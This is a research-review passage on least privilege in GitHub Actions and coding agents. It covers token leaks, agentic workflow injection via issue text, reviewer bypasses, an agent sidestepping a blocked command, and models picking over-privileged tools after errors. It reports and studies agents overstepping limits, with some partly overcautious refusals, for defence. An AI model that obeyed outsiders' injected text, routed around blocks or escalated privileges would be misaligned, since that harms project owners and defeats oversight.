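Of the 603 leaked secrets that GitGuardian found, 466 (77%) were workflow tokens. These stop working when the job ends, so the attacker would have had to use them while the job was running. Raywood's *Breached GitHub Data May Only be Short-Lived Access Tokens* reports that Endor Labs saw no sign of this. Printing the tokens in a log was also a slow way to collect them. The excess permissions on these tokens therefore increased the exposure but caused no known harm.

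The other 137 secrets included cloud keys, personal tokens and passwords for outside services, many of which last until somebody replaces them. GitGuardian could confirm that only 1% of the leaked secrets still worked when it tested them, which suggests that most owners had reacted quickly, though someone could have used the secrets before the test. Early in the investigation, SecurityWeek reported no evidence that the malicious code had sent secrets to an outside server, but anyone who read the public logs could have copied them.

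The attack spread between projects through personal tokens they had stored as secrets. The table shows what narrowing each credential would have changed.

| Credential | Effect of narrower access |
|---|---|
| First SpotBugs maintainer's token | If limited to the smaller repository, it would not have opened the main one |
| Second SpotBugs maintainer's token | If limited to SpotBugs, it would not have reached reviewdog |
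| tj-actions bot account's token | Read-only access would have protected changed-files, if the bot could have worked with it |
| Coinbase's workflow token | The attacker could have done less with it, though no damage followed anyway |
| Cloud keys and other outside secrets | No difference, because GitHub's permission scopes do not cover them |

The second maintainer's token is the clearest case for narrower access. SpotBugs and reviewdog belong to different organizations, so a fine-grained token, which covers only one owner's resources, could not have given the attacker access to both.

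It is less clear whether the tj-actions bot needed its write access. After the attack, the maintainers revoked the token, adopted least privilege and said they would stop using personal tokens in all their projects, according to SC Media. This suggests they thought the bot could do its work some other way.

Tighter token permissions would not have protected the outside secrets. A permissions block limits only the workflow token, so it does not affect which other secrets a job can read or what a stolen key can do at Amazon. If a job had only `contents: read` but also used a cloud key, the malicious action could have leaked that key just as easily. Limiting each step's permissions separately would not have helped either. Moazen and colleagues state that their system, Granite, protects only the workflow token, not repository secrets or personal tokens. To reduce this part of the damage, a project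 would have had to give the job fewer secrets, or secrets that could do less or expired sooner.

An expiry date might also have stopped the attack much earlier. The attacker used the first SpotBugs token 103 days after the maintainer added it to the workflow. If the token had been created the day it was added, with a 90-day limit, it would have expired about two weeks before the attacker used it. But an attacker who knew about the limit could have acted sooner.

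The case is mostly about access that was too broad from the start, not permission creep. The first token had been in the workflow for only eight days when the attacker stole it, and a build workflow hardly needs the power to add members to another repository. The second token may have been creep, since it is unclear whether SpotBugs still needed it. Investigators first suspected that permissions had grown in another way, because reviewdog automatically invited contributors to join and gave them write access. Its maintainer agreed that the attacker might have entered this way, but later evidence pointed to the stolen token.

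### What an attacker can do with a workflow token

In a 2026 attack, the workflow token contributed to the harm. Moazen and colleagues describe malicious JavaScript packages that ran inside a workflow step, took the job's token and used its `contents: write` permission to save stolen secrets in the victims' repositories. Without that permission, the code could not have saved the secrets there, but it could still have read them and might have sent them out another way.

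The same researchers tested how the damage depends on the permission. They copied ten jobs from eight popular repositories and replaced one action in each with a malicious version that misused a permission the original didn't need. All ten attacks worked under GitHub's normal rules. With write access to the code, the altered action could replace a dependency of AutoGPT, a framework for building AI agents. With write access to pull requests, it could approve and merge a change to the graphics library three.js. When the only unneeded permission was write access to issues, the attack consisted of posting deceptive comments. The attacks were staged on private copies, so they measure exposure rather than actual harm, but they show that a single unneeded permission can be enough for an attack to succeed.

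### When GitHub's own check fails

From February 25 to March 2, 2022, a bug let GitHub Apps get more access than their installers had granted. It affected what GitHub (2024) calls scoped tokens, which are meant to carry only part of an App's access.

GitHub (2022) told affected account owners that the bug let an App turn read access into write access, but only for kinds of resources and repositories it could already reach.

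| What the installer had granted | What the App could obtain |
|---|---|
| Read access to issues | Write access to issues |
| No access to discussions | Still none |
| Access to selected repositories | Still only those repositories |

Narrower permissions could not have prevented this failure, but they would have limited it. An installer who had left out a scope altogether was protected. Granting read access instead of write access did not help, because for those five days an App could have turned read access into write access. Even an unneeded permission to read public code, which looks harmless, could have become permission to change that code.

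According to Aqua Security's *GitHub Bug Allowed Third-Party Apps to Gain Elevated Permissions*, every token created in that period could have gained administrator access. That claim is broader than GitHub's notice supports, because an App with no access to administration settings could not have gained any. To exploit the bug, the developer would also have had to change the App's code to request the extra access.

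It is unknown whether anyone did. GitHub learned of the bug from a customer's support request. It had no evidence of malicious use, but it could not tell from its records whether any particular token had excess access, so the lack of evidence is not very reassuring. It sent the notice on June 16, three and a half months after the fix and long after every token from that period had expired. One recipient forwarded the notice to a Python mailing list and asked whether somebody could confirm that the tokens created by three installed Apps were legitimate, which was impossible to determine from the notice.

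Other failed checks have left even less room for narrower permissions to help. Three examples come from GitHub Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that organizations run on their own machines:

- An App could change most of an organization's resources outside its repositories, such as users and projects, whatever permissions it had, according to GCVE's *CVE-2022-23739* (2023).
- A limited token could gain full administrator or owner privileges. The attacker first needed an administrator's account to install a malicious App, as NVD's *CVE-2022-23741* explains.
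- Somebody who stole a user's App token could post issues and comments in that user's name on any public repository, even one outside the App's grant. NVD's *CVE-2026-14340* attributes this to a check that asked only whether the App could read the repository.

In the first two cases, the granted permissions did not limit the damage. In the third, restricting the App to a few repositories would not have kept an attacker out of other public ones. These entries describe flaws, not known attacks, and researchers reported at least two of the three through GitHub's bug bounty program.

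### Failures that nobody reports

The known cases probably overrepresent failures that were easy to notice. The theft at SpotBugs went undetected for more than three months. Investigators found it only by working backwards from the tj-actions attack, which had printed secrets in public logs. Gil and colleagues could not explain why the attacker did something so conspicuous after months of careful work. If the attacker had stopped after Coinbase, the earlier thefts might never have been discovered.

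The counts of leaked secrets also leave out private repositories, because outsiders cannot search their workflow files or read their logs. Fewer people could have read a secret in a private log, but the owner may also have had less reason to announce the leak. Failures by ordinary bots can be just as hard to see. A contributor who gives up after a stale bot closes a pull request seldom files a report, and nothing in the repository marks the closure as a mistake.

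Nobody can therefore say what share of all bot failures narrower permissions would have prevented. GitHub is best placed to provide some of the missing evidence. In its 2022 notice, GitHub said it was looking at ways to log the creation of scoped tokens in more detail. Such logs could show whether an App had ever received more access than its installer granted.

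## LLM agents that act on text written by outsiders

A scripted bot and an LLM agent can run in the same kind of job with the same token. The script does only what its author wrote, so any permissions it doesn't need go unused unless somebody changes its code, as the attacker did to tj-actions. The agent chooses what to do during the run, and an outsider's issue or comment can influence that choice. If the job has more permissions than it needs, the outsider may be able to use the extra ones through the agent.

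*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of vulnerability in 3.7% of the public workflows checked. The share is low mostly because few of those workflows put outsiders' text into a prompt, and because the most popular AI action limits who can trigger it. The study doesn't show how many of the permissions an outsider could exploit were unnecessary, and no other study seems to have measured this.

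### The same permissions, used differently

An agent in GitHub Actions gets its access from the workflow, like any other step. According to *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), this access typically includes the workflow token and a machine on which the agent can run commands. The table compares a script and an agent that both label new issues.

| | Script | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|
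| Permission the task needs | `issues: write` | `issues: write` |
| What determines the label | Rules that the author wrote | The model's reading of the issue |
| Effect of an outsider's text | Selects one of the outcomes the author planned | Can also change what the agent tries to do |
| Unneeded permission in the job | Idle unless somebody changes the code | Usable if one of the agent's tools can reach it |
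| Response to a refused command | Stops, or follows a fallback that the author wrote | May look for another way |

Khelifi and colleagues collected run logs that contain a harmless example of the last row. After sorting an issue, an agent tried to publish its summary, but a rule blocked the command. The agent wrote that it would use a different approach, then published the summary.

Outsiders may be able to take over an agent with ordinary sentences. They can also take over a script if its author carelessly pastes their text into a command, but that text has to contain valid code.

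GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes the shared access within a job as an advantage for predictable automation, because the parts work together easily, but warns that a misled agent could do widespread damage with the same access. GitHub designed its own agentic format assuming that the agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't.

### What bot research predicts

Most workflow authors leave the token's permissions at the default, and many who set limits still grant more than the job needs. If maintainers treat agents like any other step, they will install them in jobs with the same excess permissions. The first data on agents suggest this is happening, since few of the issue- and comment-triggered workflows that Ogenrwot and colleagues collected specify the token's permissions.

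The prediction is that anyone whose text the agent reads will be able to use permissions that previously went unused. This can happen only if an outsider's text reaches the model, the outsider can trigger the run, and the job has a permission worth misusing. Wang and colleagues tested the first two conditions on a large scale.

### How an issue can steer a labelling workflow

Wang and colleagues call the flaw agentic workflow injection. Their main example comes from the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When somebody opens an issue there, one job sends Codex the issue's title and text along with the maintainers' instructions, and Codex chooses the labels that fit. A second job applies them. A workflow setting let any GitHub user start this process.

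An outsider could influence the workflow at two points. Codex reads the outsider's text in the same prompt as the maintainers' instructions, so it might follow that text and misuse the first job's tools. Even if it misuses no tools, the text might influence its answer, which the second job acts on with its own write permission. Putting the agent and the write permission in separate jobs therefore doesn't help much if the second job acts on the answer without checking it.

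The second route works even if the project follows least privilege, because a labelling workflow needs permission to change issues. That permission covers every issue in the repository, not only the one that started the run. In an official triage example from Google, the script checked that the labels were valid but not that they belonged to the issues under review, so one issue could have been used to change the labels on another. Google updated the example after Wang and colleagues reported the problem.

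The prediction from bot research is too narrow because an outsider may gain the use of permissions that the agent's job needs, as well as excess ones. Removing the excess permissions doesn't address the risk from those the job needs.

### Which AI actions check who triggers them

Wang and colleagues first collected 1,033 reusable actions that connect workflows to AI, from the AI category of GitHub's marketplace and from their own searches. A language model read each action's settings and documentation and recorded what the action could do. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these records and agreed with 95.9% of the entries.

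| Property | Actions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Runs an agent with tools | 160 | 15.5% |
| Asks a model for text only | 572 | 55.4% |
| Uses no language model | 301 | 29.1% |
| Takes a prompt from the workflow | 453 | 43.9% |
| Passes the model's output to later steps | 371 | 35.9% |
| Offers control over who may trigger it | 21 | 2.0% |

The 2.0% is a share of all 1,033 actions, including 301 that turned out to contain no language model and have little need of such a control. Leaving them out raises the share to 2.9% at most, which is still very low. An action without this control isn't necessarily unsafe, since the workflow's author can add a check, for example that the person who opened the issue is a project member.

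### How many workflows are open to outsiders

The researchers then collected 13,392 workflows that use at least one of these actions, from 10,792 repositories. They call all these workflows agentic, although some only use a model to generate text.

The researchers wrote a program called TaintAWI to search the files. It marks every field that an outsider can write, such as the title of an issue, then follows that text through the workflow to a model's prompt and follows the model's answer into later commands. It discards any path that an outsider can't trigger. A written instruction to ignore suspicious requests doesn't count as a barrier, because the model reads the instruction alongside the text it is supposed to guard against.

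TaintAWI reported 519 flaws. The researchers reviewed each by hand, confirmed 496 and judged the other 23 to be false alarms. The confirmed flaws amount to 3.7% of the workflows and affect 440 repositories, or 4.1% of the collection. The researchers confirmed a flaw when they found the path open to an outsider. They didn't attack the projects, so the count of confirmed flaws doesn't measure how often a model would obey a hostile request.

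In 429 of the 496 cases (86.5%), the outsider's text came from the title or body of an issue. It came from a pull request in 50 cases and from comments in 24, with some cases counted under more than one source.

Most of the 496 flaws did not involve an agent in the strict sense. Outsiders' text reached an agent with tools in 103 cases, and in 419 it could influence a model's answer that a later script acted on. Both counts include 26 cases that had both problems. GitHub's `ai-inference` action, which only sends a prompt and returns the model's text, accounts for 393 of the flaws. A project can therefore expose its permissions to outsiders without giving a model any tools, if an ordinary script acts on the model's answer without checking it.

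### Why the share is low when access controls are rare

The count falls most at the first step, before any check on who triggered the run.

| Stage | Workflows | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Use one of the AI actions | 13,392 | 100% |
| Pass outsiders' text to a model | 881 | 6.6% |
| Remain open after checks on who can trigger them | 519 | 3.9% |
| Confirmed by hand | 496 | 3.7% |

TaintAWI could not trace a path from an outsider's text to a model in about 93% of the workflows. Some of these workflows may not contain a model, because the researchers searched for workflows using any of the collected actions, including the 301 actions that have no model. They don't report how many workflows lack a model.

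Access checks then blocked 362 of the remaining 881 workflows (41%). The share is this high even though only 2% of actions offer such checks, because workflows use a few actions much more than the rest. Anthropic's `claude-code-action`, one of the 21 with a check, appears in 5,212 of the workflows (39%). Dividing the confirmed flaws by the number of workflows gives a rate for each major action.

| Action | Offers a check on who triggers it | Workflows | Confirmed flaws | Rate |
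|---|---|---|---|---|
| `claude-code-action` | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| `codex-action` | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| `claude-code-base-action` | No | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
| `run-gemini-cli` | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| `ai-inference` | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

The two actions with a check have the lowest rates. Other differences must also contribute, because projects use these actions for different work. A workflow that summarizes new issues has to read outsiders' text, but one that updates documentation may not.

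Copying explains part of the rate for `ai-inference`. GitHub published a starter template for summarizing new issues, and its original version had a flaw that could let an outsider's text run commands in the job. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but this did not fix the copies projects had already made. Of the 519 reported flaws, 93 (nearly a fifth) were in copies of the old version.

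Workflow authors seldom added a check of their own. Only 56 of the 881 workflows (6.4%) had an effective one, while 335 (38.0%) benefited from a check in the action. The workflow token's permissions followed the same pattern. The supplier's default protects or exposes far more projects than the authors' own decisions do, and this is probably the finding from bot research that applies best to agents.

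The 3.7% could also be too low. TaintAWI follows text that the workflow file inserts into a prompt, so it can miss text that the agent looks up itself. Wang and colleagues recommend giving the agent only an issue's number and letting it fetch the text through restricted commands. This approach is safer, but the agent still reads what the outsider wrote.

TaintAWI also missed some flaws that it should have caught. The researchers ran four other scanners on the same workflows and checked 400 warnings that only those scanners raised, of which 13 were real flaws. If that rate held for all such warnings, they would add fewer than 200 flaws and bring the share to about 5%.

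### What happened after the researchers reported the flaws

Of the 496 confirmed flaws, 343 were new and 153 had already been reported by other people but not fixed. Wang and colleagues prioritized the 187 new flaws in repositories that had at least one star or one successful workflow run. The other 156 were in repositories with neither, so many of those workflows may never have worked. The number of flaws in actively used workflows is therefore smaller than 496, but Wang and colleagues don't say by how much.

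The flaws were difficult to report because in 102 of the 187 cases, the repository offered no private way to report a security problem. The researchers first had to ask those maintainers to provide one. They formally reported the other 85. By publication, maintainers had responded in 26 cases and accepted or fixed the flaw in 24 of them. The other two responses were acknowledgements, from the OpenAI and Google repositories.

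Maintainers who looked at a report nearly always agreed with it, which supports the researchers' manual review. The other 161 cases are harder to interpret because some maintainers may have abandoned their projects or missed the message, and others may have thought the risk too small to answer.

### Warnings in the agents' instructions

An author can warn an agent in its written instructions that issues and comments may be hostile. Khelifi and colleagues took a random sample of files in GitHub's own agentic format and sorted the instructions in 288 of them by type to see what authors include.

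| Type of instruction | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Describes the task | 97.6% |
| Limits the scope, such as which files or actions are allowed | 76.7% |
| Any safety instruction | 25.0% |
| Restricts the environment, such as network or file access | 13.9% |
| Addresses prompt injection | 9.4% |
| Protects confidential information | 7.3% |

The 9.4% represents 27 files, with a sampling error of plus or minus about three percentage points. One of the 27 is a workflow at Microsoft Azure that generates code libraries. It instructs the agent to treat issue and comment text as untrusted and never to follow arbitrary instructions in it.

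The other 90.6% of files may still be protected, and Khelifi and colleagues caution that missing text doesn't show a lack of protection. They coded only the written instructions, not the settings block at the top of each file, so they did not count any limits that GitHub enforces. These include read-only access for the agent, the `safe-outputs` checks and, as GitHub's *Security Best Practices* explains, a default block on pull requests from forks.

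A warning doesn't show that a workflow is safe either, because the model may not follow it. The 9.4% is best read as the share of authors who addressed the problem in writing. To estimate exposure, researchers would also have to read the settings and exclude workflows that never handle outsiders' text.

### How often outsiders could set off an agent

Workflow files show what an agent may do, but not how often it runs. The GH-AWTrace dataset, by Khelifi and colleagues, links workflows in GitHub's agentic format from 5,051 repositories to 4.1 million runs between August 2025 and September 2026. The table shows what started the runs that left usable logs during the last 90 days of that period. A workflow can appear in more than one row.

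| Trigger | Workflows with logs | Logs |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 4,766 (78.9%) | 252,691 (44.9%) |
| Pull request, under the target repository's own access | 59 (1.0%) | 73,594 (13.1%) |
| Pull request, ordinary trigger | 365 (6.0%) | 61,224 (10.9%) |
| Comment on an issue or pull request | 171 (2.8%) | 58,312 (10.4%) |
| New or changed issue | 304 (5.0%) | 26,719 (4.7%) |

Most of the workflows ran on a schedule, which helps explain why so few authors mention prompt injection. But workflows that respond to people run much more often. The last four rows, together with reviews and discussions, account for about 227,000 logs, or 40% of the total and roughly 2,500 a day.

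Maintainers also open issues and write comments, and the published totals don't separate the runs they trigger from those triggered by outsiders. Agents that run on a schedule can read outsiders' text too, as in Google's triage example, which collected issues that anyone could have written.

Many triggers also led to no work. More than a million of the log archives the researchers downloaded were empty. In an early check of 2,900 empty archives, 2,699 came from runs in which every job was skipped. Some of those jobs may have been skipped because a permission check blocked an outsider, but a job can also be skipped because an issue lacks a certain label.

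Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files that mentioned `claude-code-action` in September 2026, nearly six times the number in Wang and colleagues' collection. The two searches used different counting methods, so the difference isn't a growth rate, but GitHub today probably has more flaws than the 496 confirmed. Agents outside GitHub's format are probably even more common.

### What a misled agent can reach

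Wang and colleagues judged from the files that outsiders could exploit the flaws. Isbarov and colleagues ran attacks on real GitHub machines, using temporary repositories they created for the tests. They tried 11 attack scenarios on five workflows that used agents from four providers. Every provider's agent was susceptible to at least one severe attack. They ran each scenario five times and got the same result each time on GitHub.

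The tests used the providers' published workflows, except that the trigger of the Gemini workflow was changed so that outsiders' pull requests ran with access to the repository's secrets. The Gemini results therefore don't describe the workflow as Google supplied it. The tests also covered only fully automatic workflows. If a maintainer had to approve each run, these attacks could succeed only in runs the maintainer approved.

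Isbarov and colleagues report that leading models increasingly resist hostile instructions in the text of an issue or pull request. The most serious weaknesses were in how the agent was integrated with the job. Most of the 496 flaws that Wang and colleagues counted came from issue text, so fewer would probably be exploitable with a current leading model. But a project that relies on the model's resistance has no protection when that resistance fails.

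The job's setup also determined many of the outcomes. Isbarov and colleagues tested 69 possible attack routes on real machines, and 14 worked. Many of the others failed because the platform isolated the agent or blocked its network access. The researchers had included routes they expected to fail, so 14 in 69 isn't a typical success rate. Three established simulators, which test agents without real machines, missed at least ten of the 14 working routes. Testing the model alone can therefore give a poor idea of what an agent could do in a particular repository.

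Two cases show whose permission an outsider can end up using:

- In a demonstration on his company's own test repositories, Levi, in *GitLost*, got an agent to publish the contents of a private repository, using the workflow's read access to other repositories in the organization.
- In February 2026, somebody used Cline's own publishing token to release an unauthorized version of its coding tool, and isotope13's *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw* traces the token to an AI issue-triage workflow that the project had removed without revoking the credential.

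The first case shows that an agent with only read access can still do harm if it can read private data. The second resembles permission creep, because the token stayed valid after the workflow that exposed it had ended. But Cline may still have needed the token to publish its packages. If so, the mistake was to keep using a token that others might have obtained, and a review of unused permissions would not have caught it.

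### How much excess permission adds

Wang and colleagues also recorded what outsiders might cause each vulnerable workflow to do. In 391 of the 496 cases (78.8%), the workflow could change something on GitHub, such as a label or comment. It could run commands or other tools in 307 cases and write files in 81. These categories overlap and include both minor nuisances and serious damage. They also don't separate permissions the workflow needed from those it didn't.

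GitHub's template for summarizing issues suggests that a good part of the risk comes from permissions a job needs. The template had the flaw even though its permissions block gave write access only to issues, which the job needed to post its summary. The narrow block would have limited what an attacker could do with the token, for example by preventing changes to the project's code. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the 93 copies kept the block.

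TaintAWI records the permissions in each workflow file, so researchers could probably use its existing data to answer much of the question of whether agents have more access than they need. They could compare the permissions of each of the 496 workflows with those its task requires. If many labelling and summarizing jobs could write to the code, that would confirm the prediction from bot research. If most had only the permissions they needed, projects would gain more from controlling who can start the agent and checking its output before a script acts on it. Files without a permissions block would remain uncertain, because outsiders can't see the repository's default.

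## Instructions, approvals and enforced limits for coding agents

A developer who doesn't want a coding agent to publish a package can say so in the agent's instruction file, have the tool ask for approval before it runs a command, or set a rule that blocks the publishing command. The first option depends on the agent following the instruction, the second on a person refusing the command, and the third on software enforcing the rule.

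| | What it depends on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | The model follows it | The model overlooks it, misreads it or follows an outsider's text instead |
| Approval prompt | A person reads the request and judges it correctly | The person approves without reading, or doesn't recognize the danger |
| Enforced limit | The platform checks each action against a fixed rule | Nobody has set the rule, or the agent finds a route that it doesn't cover |

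Bot research suggests that people will rely mostly on instructions and approvals rather than enforced limits. Most workflow authors leave the token's permissions at the default, and very few configuration files for coding agents set any permissions. Bot research also suggests that people will pay less attention to approval prompts as the prompts multiply, much as maintainers stopped following bots that sent too many notifications. Attention does seem to fade, but in the best test so far, people missed most dangerous commands even at the start of a session.

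### Written rules without a matching control

Developers give Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, standing instructions in a `CLAUDE.md` file. The model reads the file, but nothing enforces the instructions. Separate settings can allow a command, block it or require approval, and a sandbox can restrict which files and network addresses the agent can reach.

For *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) collected `CLAUDE.md` files from 481 public repositories to find out how often these built-in controls could enforce what developers write. A program picked out 4,661 lines or sentences containing words such as "must" or "never", and a language model classified 870 of them as security-related.

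Only about 4–16% of the security rules had a matching control, depending on how closely the control had to fit. The language model found a match for 144 of the 870 rules (16.6%). Two security practitioners then checked a sample of 180 segments. Judging by their answers, only about 35% of the model's matches (roughly 50) were real, and the model had missed about a third of the actual security rules. Correcting for these errors gives Yan's strictest estimate, 4.4%.

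Two rules from the study show the difference:

- "Do not run rails credentials" has a matching control. Claude Code sees each command before it runs, so a setting can block this one.
- "Never commit secrets or tokens" has none. The agent has to be able to commit, and the built-in controls can check commands and file paths but not whether a commit contains a password. The project would need to add a tool that scans for secrets.

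Both are ordinary sentences in the same kind of file, and a developer can't tell from the file which one Claude Code could enforce.

The strict estimate counts only controls that cover a rule completely. Yan found no built-in control that matched a rule to run `npm publish` only when making a release, because an approval setting would interrupt every use of the command. But a person would then have to approve each use, and that person probably knows whether a release is under way. Built-in controls could therefore partly enforce more than 4.4% of the rules.

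The study doesn't show how many rules were enforced, because Yan did not check whether projects had switched on the matching controls or enforced other rules with their own scripts and tests. Yan also didn't run the agent to see whether it followed the rules. The files came mostly from new projects, and 58% of the repositories had no stars. The search for rule words missed about a third of the security rules in 50 files that one practitioner read in full.

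### How commercial agents ask for permission

For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026 to see how users set permissions and whether the agents respect them. OpenAI's Codex was the only one built mainly for coding, although Yan's paper describes the five as including Claude Code.

| Agent | How it handled permission | What the user could not do |
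|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked before every action that a permission covered | Turn the requests off or approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Acted in a remote browser without asking, even in Gmail | Set any permissions for that browser |
| Claude | Usually asked, but sometimes approved an action automatically | Stop the automatic approvals without blocking the tool |
| Claude Cowork | Asked for access to files | Withdraw that access within the app |
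| Codex | Asked by default, with automatic review as an option | Use automatic review for some tools and not others |

Michael and Roesner conclude that these products tend to offer either frequent prompts or automatic decisions that users can barely see or adjust. The Claude chatbot mixed the two. With the setting on "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded the action as not requiring approval. A user could reasonably have thought the setting was an enforced limit, but a model was making part of the decision.

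The way Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, kept file permissions could lead directly to permission creep. A new session started without earlier permissions, but an old session kept its file access, and anyone who reopened it got that access back. Users could permanently withdraw it only through the operating system's own controls or by uninstalling the app. Research prototypes were often worse in this respect. Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

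They could judge these closed products only from the outside, and the companies may have changed them since.

### Whether a 93% approval rate shows fatigue

Papers on agent permissions often mention that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission prompts. For example, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as a case of approval fatigue. The figure comes from a single sentence in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), which gives no sample, period or method. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported a rate of 97%.

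Neither figure is good evidence of fatigue, because most requests are probably reasonable. If one request in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, one percentage point less than a reviewer who never looked. When Anthropic tested its automatic reviewer on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Users who reject 3% to 7% of requests are stricter than that, though they may sometimes reject a harmless action because they want the work done differently.

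Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a routine command does, so this rate is weak evidence of how carefully they read commands.

In an experiment by Anthropic, a research company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

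The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the prediction from bot research, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. The testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands overall, and they would still have missed 83% if the rejection rate had stayed at 17%. Some may not have recognized the danger, or may not have cared what happened to a test environment.

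The decline itself is a little uncertain. Anthropic does not say whether the swap was timed at random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have differed from the others. The company was also defending its decision to make automatic review the default.

Developers' own accounts suggest their attention is selective. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered the questions about permissions.

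| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges | 76.6% |
| Are more willing to grant read-only access | 98.1% |

These are self-reports, and people may overstate how carefully they read. The last row is also less reassuring than it looks, because an agent with read-only access can still leak private data, as Levi's demonstration on GitHub showed.

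Fewer prompts do not automatically lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the participants had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, and another relied on an automatic reviewer. The third group set rules in advance to allow, forbid or require approval for four kinds of action, such as deleting something or spending money.

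The people who set rules saw 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for the people who judged every action, but their rate of blocking the seven excessive actions was 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, they had approved 133 at a prompt. If the number of prompts were the main problem, this group should have done better. But the three designs also differed in other ways, and 18 prompts are probably too few to tire many people.

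### Standing permissions and automatic review

Developers can avoid approval prompts by granting permission in advance. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed a program such as Python to run any script, which is nearly as permissive. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off.

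Such a rule becomes permission creep if it outlasts the task it was made for. Anthropic's figures show that broad permissions are becoming more common, but not how many of them people still need.

In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review, which it calls auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Fixed rules still decide the simplest cases, and a second model approves or blocks the rest. The second model is given the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

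This review replaces the approval prompt, but it is still a judgment, not a fixed limit. In a test Anthropic published in March, the reviewer missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For instance, a request to "clean up" a pull request does not clearly authorize overwriting the branch's history.

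Rathee and colleagues also describe how the reviewer blocks a command that deletes everything in a folder but allows the agent to run a harmlessly named Python file containing the same command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Auto mode also leaves old permissions in the settings file. While it is on, it ignores rules broad enough to let any code run, since these would bypass the reviewer, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A developer could forget such a rule for months and then reactivate it without noticing.

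When an agent runs in GitHub Actions, there is usually nobody to answer an approval prompt. If the automatic reviewer keeps blocking an agent in an unattended run, Claude Code ends the run instead of asking a person. During these runs, a project therefore has to rely on the model, any automatic reviewer and the limits that GitHub enforces.

### Which tools agents choose

An agent may use more power than a task needs even if nobody attacks it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios. Six of the models each chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of the scenarios.

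In each scenario, the model had five turns to complete a task and six tools that could each do it, three ordinary and three with broader powers. To change an employee's manager, for example, the model could use the personnel system's normal form or write directly to the database, bypassing the usual checks. The ordinary tools returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection, so the model had to retry, try another tool or move to a more powerful one. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the model used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

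The rates of over-privileged choices ranged from under 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Errors triggered many of these choices. GPT-5.2 made an over-privileged choice in 53 scenarios, and in 48 of them it had already tried at least one ordinary tool.

The "six of 11" count is not very stable. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios on eight models, including seven of the original 11. Two of the six that had exceeded 30% fell well below it, DeepSeek-v3.2 from 31.8% to 18.6% and Llama-3.1-8B from 55.9% to 12.9%. Differences in settings and hosting may explain part of the drops.

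The measure can also understate the problem because it doesn't count cases where a model tries each ordinary tool once and then uses a powerful one, even though a retry would have worked. Kimi K2.5 made an over-privileged choice by the original definition in 18.0% of scenarios, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%.

Parkinson and colleagues also tested whether telling the model to use the least privilege would help. In a separate condition, they labelled each tool with its level of power. The table shows how often the five larger models used a powerful tool at any point.

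| Model | No guidance | Labels only | Instruction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 76.5% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 71.3% | 67.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

The written instruction reduced the use of powerful tools on four of the five models, and adding labels usually reduced it further. Even with both, three of the models used a powerful tool in more than a third of the scenarios. Claude's rates were low partly because it often stopped and reported the errors instead of finishing the task. As a result, it completed only 19.9% of the tasks without guidance.

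An enforced limit would have worked in every scenario, because the model can't choose a tool it doesn't have and the ordinary tools were always enough. In real projects, developers seldom know in advance exactly which tools will be enough. The tools in the scenarios were also simulated, only 67 of the scenarios were about coding, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since.

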